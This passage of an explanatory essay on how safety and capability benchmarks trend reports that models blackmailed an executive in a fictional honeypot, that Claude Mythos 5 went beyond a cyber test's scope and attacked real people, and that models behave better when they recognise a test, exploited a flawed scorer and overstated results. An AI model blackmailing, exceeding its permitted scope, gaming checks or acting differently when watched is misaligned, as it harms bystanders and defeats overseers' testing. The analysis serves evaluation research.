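A commenter on the post, shash42, objected that the correlations describe how AI has developed so far. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have done more safety work on them, so both scores could rise together even if capability contributed nothing to safety. Researchers could also lower a correlation by choosing a different set of models. adamk accepted that the correlations do not show cause and might change with new models or new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding which problems will persist.

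Ren and colleagues repeated the study with 27 base models, which had not yet had most of the usual safety training. TruthfulQA scores still had a 0.70 correlation with general capability, which suggests that later safety training is not the main explanation for the pattern. The negative correlation for sycophancy was also almost the same as in the chat models.

The pattern was different for jailbreaks, where more capable models tended to be less resistant to human-written attacks. The correlation between capability and resistance was −0.79 among the base models and −0.31 among the chat models. Chat training, which usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, probably offset much of the added vulnerability that came with capability. The correlation among base models may also be stronger partly because a weak base model can "resist" an attack by producing nonsense.

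Comparing models within a family, as Ruan and colleagues did, would give better evidence. adamk also thinks the method works best on models made with the same techniques. Eight of the 26 chat models were from the Qwen-1.5 family, but the published correlations combine all the families. The models' wide range of sizes also makes high correlations more likely, as it does for capability benchmarks.

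### Newer models

These results are from 2024 and cover open models far weaker than those of late 2026. Later studies have repeated parts of the analysis with other benchmarks, and most found little relation between capability and safety.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' propensity for dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability using LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a *safety* benchmark for alignment with human preferences. Researchers evidently disagree about whether it measures capability or safety.

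A closer repetition comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, who measured capability with MMLU and GPQA in models released in 2024 and 2025. They compared it with two kinds of safe behaviour, and later added newer models:

| Behaviour | Correlation in 21 models | Correlation in the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) |
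| Refusing forbidden requests despite jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 (41 models) |

Both correlations shifted towards more capable models being safer, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Correlations from small groups of models can be very misleading. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. In the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16.

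After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the remaining variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. The study included few models from each company, and it measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, which do not test a model's ability to act as an agent. Still, a large difference in safety scores between equally capable models suggests that developers' choices affect those scores.

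Wang and colleagues also point out that a weak model can look safe. AgentHarm gives a model harmful jobs that take several steps and scores how much of each job it completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models compared and the second-lowest score on GPQA. If it did well on AgentHarm partly because it wasn't capable enough to complete the jobs, a more capable successor would score worse even if its developer did the same safety work.

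*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's lives, includes pairs of recent models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences in training, although these pairs also differ in generation. There was little sign on this test that greater capability improved safety.

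### Knowing an answer and declining to guess

A factually reliable model knows many facts and admits when it does not know one. Its knowledge should improve with capability, but its habit of admitting ignorance may not, which makes factual reliability a useful current case. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that greater accuracy cannot eliminate false answers, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can always decline to answer when it is uncertain.

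Most exams give no reason to decline. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that takes away a point for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only if p is above one half. A model that wants the best score should therefore answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software.

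The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark and publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

or the share of the questions it failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. "Guessing" is a loose description, since a model may also be wrong because it learned something false.

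In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put the guessing rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, on an earlier version of the test that still included some saturated questions. Yet GPT-6 Astra was only about three points behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the firm's general capability index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). If willingness to decline came mainly from spillover, models this close in capability should have had similar guessing rates.

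The most knowledgeable model in the autumn results, Claude Fable 5.1, probably guessed even more often. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, which implies a guessing rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon was therefore more reliable by this scoring, although it knew less than Fable 5.1.

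The spread suggests that developers' training choices have a large effect on guessing, but Google's low rates could be a side effect of other training rather than the result of deliberate work on guessing. Changes over time make targeted effort more plausible. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% guessing rate. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. General progress in knowledge is unlikely to explain such a sudden change in behaviour.

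A rough calculation separates the effect of knowing more from the effect of guessing less. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol answered 58% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered 62%. Wrong answers would then have fallen from about 39% of all questions to 19%. If Astra had guessed as readily as Sol when it did not know the answer, its extra knowledge would have reduced wrong answers only to 35%. About four-fifths of the improvement would therefore have come from guessing less, although a user who looked only at the number of wrong answers might have attributed all of it to greater knowledge.

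However, a low guessing rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The guessing rate can even rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose one model answers 40% of questions correctly and 30% wrongly, and declines the rest. Its guessing rate is 50%. Its successor answers 80% correctly and 15% wrongly. The successor gives half as many wrong answers, but its guessing rate is 75%, because the share of questions it doesn't answer correctly has fallen even more, from 60% to 20%. Readers need both the accuracy and the guessing rate to tell whether a new model has more knowledge or declines more often when it lacks the answer.

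## What happens to a safety score once developers train against the failure, or stop testing for it?

Training against a known failure can reduce its measured rate to nearly zero while barely changing the rates of related failures. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how this happened with a failure that became well known in 2025.

### The blackmail scenario

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of a fictional company's email account. In the best-known scenario, the model had a goal such as serving American interests. It then read that an executive was about to have it wiped and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96% of runs, and models from several other developers also resorted to blackmail. Researchers call a test like this a honeypot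 because it offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Haiku 4.5 in October, so the rate fell from 96% to zero in about five months.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the same account, traces the original failure to a gap in training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not prepare the model to act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had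 a name other than Claude. They also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but the rate fell slightly during that training.

The failure therefore began as neglect. The company was working hard on safety in conversations, but too little of the benefit carried over to models that use tools.

### Training close to the test and far from it

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the failure by training on imitations of the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They measured the result on three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation.

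The reasons given in the examples mattered more. Kutasov and colleagues added instructions that encouraged the model to think about its values when generating new answers, then removed those instructions before training. Training on these answers cut the rate to 3%, and using more examples cut it to 1%.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three honeypots |
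|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Imitations of the test, showing good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Imitations that also show ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of those imitations | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples are quite different from the test because the user, not the model, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model helps them think it through. Most of the benefit came from a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

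Both methods end at about 1% on the honeypots, so we can't tell from them which is better. On Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, training on imitations of the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the imitations risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

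The long run of perfect scores since Haiku 4.5 therefore has two causes. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on imitations of the honeypots, and used the broader methods from Opus 4.5 onwards. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The blackmail test therefore overstated Sonnet 4.5's improvement, and couldn't show the real improvement in Opus 4.5 because the score was already at the floor.

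Other training that had nothing to do with blackmail also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that started reinforcement learning with better behaviour kept their lead throughout. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety conversations made the honeypot scores improve somewhat faster. Safety training can evidently improve behaviour in situations very different from its examples, but how far the improvement extends depends on what the examples teach.

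These results all come from one company's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. The comparison of the two methods used an older version of the assessment, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

An incident in July 2026 showed that a Claude model could still behave harmfully outside familiar tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual hacking safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to attack people unconnected to the test by targeting software they relied on. The hacking exercise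 differs from the blackmail scenario in too many ways to measure how well the earlier training carried over, but the preceding months of zero scores on blackmail gave little warning of this behaviour.

### Fair answers and biased associations

Tests of social bias can also miss much of the bias they are meant to find. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model may reject a stereotype when asked about it directly but still rely on it in other tasks. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people. Their implicit association test measures how quickly a person pairs certain words, on the theory that people make stereotyped pairs faster.

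Response speed tells researchers little about a language model, so Bai and colleagues had models sort words instead. A prompt might give two names, Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work, and ask the model to choose a name for each word. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that concern home) + (share of Ben's words that concern work) − 1

If the model assigns eight words to each name, and seven of Julia's are about home and seven of Ben's are about work, the score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 0.75. A score of 0 means no association, 1 means a complete stereotype and −1 means its reverse.

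Bai and colleagues tested eight models that developers had trained to follow human values for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Stereotyped associations were widespread. They then asked the models to make decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical jobs and candidates with Caucasian names for supervisory ones. It also tended to suggest that women study the humanities and men study science.

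The word test alone would be weak evidence of harm. It pushes the model to sort the words, and a model could pair "Julia" with "home" because it has learned the stereotype, without acting on it. The decisions are more worrying because people might ask a model to make them. The study shows that a good score on direct questions is a poor guide to the choices a model will make. But it did not compare models before and after training for fairness, so it cannot show how much that training reduced either kind of bias. A developer could also train on the word test, and researchers would then need another indirect test.

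### Recognising the test

A model may also do well on a safety test because it recognises it is being tested. *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations*, by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, describes an early case. When Apollo showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 a transcript of a test and asked what the conversation was for, the model almost always identified it as a test of alignment.

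Results from the original blackmail study suggested that recognizing a test could affect a model's behavior. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. These figures do not prove that recognizing the test prevented blackmail, because a model that had already decided to blackmail Kyle might have been more inclined to call the situation real.

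Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests for *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a research note published by METR. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot.

A model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to estimate how often awareness of a test affected the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the result as 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

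Telling a model that it is being tested can change its safety score. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this with a honeypot that invites models to take a dishonest shortcut. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and used one honeypot.

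An effect that large could create a false trend. If a model misbehaves at rate r₁ when it recognises a test and at rate r₀ when it does not, and it recognises a share q of the tests, then

measured rate = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

If Fable 5.2's 7% and 34% are the misbehaviour rates for tests a model recognises and tests it doesn't, a model that recognised 20% of the tests would have a measured rate of about 29%. If a later version recognised 90% of them, the rate would be about 10%. The chart would show misbehaviour falling by two-thirds, even if the model behaved exactly as before whenever it did not suspect a test. The real effect could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised the honeypot without the added line.

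peralice saw something like this in practice. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it also took advantage of a badly designed scoring program in an ordinary programming task, and seemed to overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. Its better honeypot score may therefore say more about honeypots than about honesty.

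Safety training can make a model recognize tests more often. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes work with OpenAI in which some alignment training at least doubled how often the model o3 showed awareness of being tested. When a developer trains against a failure and the measured failure rate falls, part of the drop may therefore come from the model recognizing the test and behaving better during it, which won't help users.

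Testers cannot simply discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Claude Mythos acted as though it had recognised a test, with no trace of this in its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that the wording of a prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. Six models refused test prompts 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than prompts resembling everyday use. Some of that gap may arise because prompts written to test safety are often more harmful than what people normally ask.

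Recognising a test also does not always improve a model's behaviour. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind project that places honeypots in real software, found that recognition usually suppressed scheming, but some models schemed anyway. In AISI's replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised deserves less weight, because the model might behave differently elsewhere. Keeping the prompts secret does not solve this, since a model can recognise a kind of test it has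 never seen.

### Which safety tests do developers still report?

Measuring a trend also requires someone to keep running the test. Capability results are fairly easy to compare because developers tend to report the same few benchmarks when they release a model. Safety reporting is much less consistent. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other leading developers mostly tested their models on different benchmarks for responsible AI.

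Developers have many safety tests to choose from. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. Developers' release publications and popular benchmark collections used only a small fraction of these datasets, and the selection varied greatly from one to the next.

A developer may stop publishing a safety score for several reasons. The test may have become too easy, in which case little is lost. The developer may have stopped working on the problem, or it may still run the test and prefer not to publish a poor result. It may also have found a better way to look for the same failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring models during training and use, and auditing them by trying to provoke misbehaviour. A company that moved staff from fixed tests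 to monitoring could be paying more attention to safety while publishing fewer comparable scores.

Selective reporting can also produce an upward trend by itself. Suppose four developers score 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% on a safety test, for an average of 70%. The next year their models score the same, but the two weakest developers leave the test out of their reports, so the published average rises to 85%. To avoid this, a researcher can follow only the developers that report every year, or run the test on all the models. Running the test is better because it does not depend on what companies choose to publish, but it becomes impossible once a company withdraws an old closed model.

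### A robustness test that outlived its field's attention

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of these reporting problems. It is a public leaderboard for image classifiers that have to withstand deliberate tampering. Its best-known task uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. An attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can barely see. A program called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, looks for a change that makes the classifier choose the wrong class. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right.

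Testing with a fixed attack encourages developers to design defences that beat only that attack. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of classifier it accepts, excluding, for example, those that use randomness as a defence. It also accepts stronger attacks from other researchers, which can lower an existing entry's score.

Robust accuracy rose from about 60% in 2019 to nearly 67% in early 2021, then stayed there for almost two years. It then rose again, even though many researchers began moving to language models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.7%, and *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) later reported 75.3%.

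Much of the gain in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Pang and colleagues, came from progress in another field, image generation. Earlier record holders had already trained their classifiers on extra pictures made by an image generator. By 2023 other researchers had built better generators for their own purposes, and Wang, Pang and colleagues used one to make the extra pictures. The two-year pause was therefore partly a wait for a better generator. More people working on robustness might not have ended it much sooner, unless they had built that generator themselves.

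There is also good evidence that the task is hard. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy grows with classifier size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated pictures. Their equations predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that scaling up alone is an impractical way to get far beyond the 74% they reached. They estimate that people would level off near 90% too, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly match their labels. A classifier at 75% is therefore about 15 points below the likely ceiling.

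The same study found that earlier record holders had divided their compute poorly between model size and data, and Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best result with 20% less training compute. Progress was slow mainly because the problem was hard, but partly because nobody had done the work to find these gains.

Measured against the 90% ceiling, progress had not slowed by the end of 2024, despite the excitement about language models. The rise from 66.6% to 70.7% closed about 18% of the remaining gap, and the rise from 70.7% to 75.3% closed about 24%.

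To interpret a flat stretch on a leaderboard like this, a researcher could begin by counting attempts:

gain in a year = number of attempts × average gain per attempt

Suppose 20 attempts raise the record by 4 points in one year, an average of 0.2 points each. If 5 attempts raise it by 1 point the next year, the average gain is unchanged, and progress slowed because there were fewer attempts. If 20 attempts raise it by only 1 point, the average gain has fallen to a quarter of what it was, which suggests that the record has become harder to raise. Near a ceiling, the share of the remaining gap closed is a fairer measure than points gained.

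Attempts are difficult to count accurately. A leaderboard lists only the entries people chose to submit and leaves out most failures, so it makes the task look easier than it is. Difficulty and lack of attention are also linked, because researchers tend to leave a problem when it stops producing results. If the most skilled people leave first, the average gain will fall even though the task is no harder. Equations like those of Bartoldson and colleagues can help, because they predict how much compute a given improvement should take. A lack of progress is weak evidence of a limit if nobody has used that much compute, but if a capable team has used it and still fallen short, the task is probably harder than the equations imply.

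## What can hidden test sets fix?

A hidden test set can expose scores that depend on memorised answers or on tuning to particular questions. It is much less useful for finding out why a model got better at a type of task, or whether developers were still working on that kind of task.

Suppose testers split a benchmark at random, publish one half and hide the other. The best model starts at 60% on both halves. A year later, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

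| What developers did during the year | Published half | Hidden half |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the published questions and answers | 80% | 60% |
| Practised on new questions of the same type | 80% | 80% |
| Made their models better in general | 80% | 80% |
| Turned to other work | 60% | 60% |

Training on the published questions opens a gap between scores on the published and hidden halves of the test. The only other cause is tuning, which can open a smaller gap. A developer who tries a hundred versions of a model and keeps the one with the best published score is partly selecting for luck on the published questions.

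### ImageNet, rebuilt

Few old benchmarks have a hidden test set, so researchers have had to build one afterwards. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new pictures, by repeating the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test pictures. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers much the same instructions for choosing them.

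Image classifiers from a decade of research scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. For the best models, that was a loss of about five years of progress. The drop has three possible parts:

drop = tuning to the old pictures + difference in difficulty + chance

With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one point either way. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. This suggests that tuning wasn't the main cause, because researchers had adjusted the later models through more rounds of testing on the same pictures, which should have made them lose the most. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old pictures came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10, it came with about 1.7 points.

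Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder. They had recorded how often workers agreed that a picture showed a given object. When they built a test set from the pictures with the most agreement, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original. On a set matched to the original's level of agreement, models scored 12 points lower on average. Choosing different correctly labelled pictures from the same pool could therefore change accuracy by about 14 points.

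This explanation leaves a puzzle, since the matched set should have been about as easy as the original. Noise may be part of the answer. As few as ten workers judged each picture, so some unclear pictures would have had high agreement by luck, and a set chosen by agreement would be harder than it seemed. Years of tuning may also have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which Recht and colleagues could not rule out. A proper check would need pictures that ImageNet's creators had set aside at the beginning.

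The dispute matters less for a trend than for a single score. From AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose 26.4 points on the old test images and 28.2 points on the new ones. The progress was real, and a researcher with a hidden test set would have plotted nearly the same trend.

### New arithmetic problems

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, so they have more opportunity to memorise answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without any help from language models.

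The researchers took more care than most to match the new problems to GSM8K in difficulty. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some later models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Leading models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that leaked questions were part of the cause.

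Developers of the leading models may have been more careful to remove test questions from their training data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with large drops had real skill. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

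A model can show only a small drop on GSM1k even if it had special preparation. In the equal-preparation experiment described earlier, practice explained nearly all of a 19-point lead on GSM8K, more than twice the largest drop on GSM1k. The studies covered different models, but their results differ because a model that has practised hundreds of thousands of arithmetic exercises will also do well on unpublished arithmetic problems.

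### Public practice and a hidden exam

Some benchmarks now include a hidden set from the start. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced a test of AI risk and reliability from the industry consortium MLCommons. Developers can use its public practice prompts to look for weaknesses, but hidden official prompts determine the result, so a developer who only taught a model the right response to each practice prompt would gain little on the official ones.

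Developers are meant to use the practice prompts to prepare for this kind of test, and users benefit if a model becomes safer as a result. But the model may become safer only on prompts like these, as happened when Anthropic trained a model on imitations of its blackmail test. Hidden scenarios of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem.

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, has two hidden test sets. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that 800 of the first version's 1,000 tasks were public, 100 were "semi-private" and 100 were fully private. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the developers' servers. It uses the fully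 private tasks for contest entries that it can run itself.

Hiding the tasks did not prevent developers from preparing for that type of task. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that a developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After the model had trained on millions of such puzzles, few hidden ones would be unfamiliar to it. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. This suggests that the model had trained on ARC material, but does not show how much that raised its score.

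Scores on the second version rose quickly. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the semi-private tasks in May 2025. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning contest score rose from 24% on the private tasks in 2025 to 91% in 2026. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 36% on the contest's public leaderboard. General ability can hardly explain such a small model's score, so targeted effort alone can evidently raise scores on hidden tasks substantially.

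### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 70%

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation published 25 games and kept 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. It gave the hidden games mostly different mechanics from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

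This is nearly the opposite of GSM1k's design, which closely copies the public test. A close copy is good for detecting memorised answers because a drop in scores is hard to attribute to harder questions. A hidden set that differs more from the public one is harder to prepare for, but a drop could mean that the games are harder.

An experiment before the launch gave mixed results on how far preparation carries over. Researchers wrote software to help a model play three of the public games, and the foundation then tested it on others. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one of these other games but stayed at 0% on another.

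By July the public games were no longer a useful guide to the hidden ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 99% on the public games with purpose-built software and existing Claude models. The best verified score on the semi-private games was then 7.8%, though that test did not use their software. Within two months the hidden scores had jumped too:

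| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The developer's setup also lets it keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. The September figures, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, differ by 37 points even though the model and the hidden games were the same. Keeping the games hidden therefore does not settle which setup gives the fairer measure.

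The scoring also makes the rise look steeper. For each level, the score is roughly

(actions a person needs / actions the model needs)²

A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. If it takes only 1.2 times as many, it scores 69%. Models also lose points for levels they don't finish, so part of the rise in models' scores comes from finishing more levels and part from using fewer actions.

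Memorised solutions probably do not explain the jump, since the games were hidden. Better settings cannot explain it, because the table compares models on the standard setup. The remaining explanations are general progress and training aimed at games of this kind.

OpenAI was paying attention to the test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff studied GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July. They found that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually its oldest moves as well. Changing the two settings responsible raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The published work changed only the settings, so it doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model for the test.

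There is also a good case for spillover, because developers were already working hard on coding agents, which must keep track of long tasks. Anthropic and Google made large gains as well. On the standard setup, Faisal reports scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. But the benchmark was famous, and all three companies could have practised for it.

Other models' results show that skill at the older puzzles is not enough to do well at the newer games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines may have prepared the model for the older type of puzzle, or the games may require abilities that a small model lacks.

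The ARC-AGI-3 competition is a clearer example of targeted effort. Tufa Labs won it with 72.6%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard. The entry used an open model on a single graphics card, with software that tested guesses about each game's rules and saved the confirmed ones in files. Even this system benefited from spillover, because it started from a capable general model.

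The contest and the commercial tests used different games and conditions, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, a system built for these games and a general-purpose model can both score a little over 70% on hidden tasks. A researcher would need either OpenAI's training records or results on unfamiliar games in a quite different format to find out how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's score came from targeted effort.

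### Each test gives something away

A hidden test set becomes less reliable with use, even if no questions leak. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model that would each get 60% of all such questions right, with independent errors. On a hidden test of 100 questions, the best of the 20 will score about 69% by luck. With 10,000 questions, it will score about 61%. Real versions share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but a developer can make it larger by using each result to design the next version.

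In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals less about the hidden test set. It shows a new score only if the entry beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the best so far is 70% and the margin is one point, the leaderboard shows 70% for entries that score 69.8% and 70.4%. The participant cannot tell which scored higher, so they have little feedback to tune towards. Blum and Hardt proved limits on the leaderboard's error and tested the method on real contest entries.

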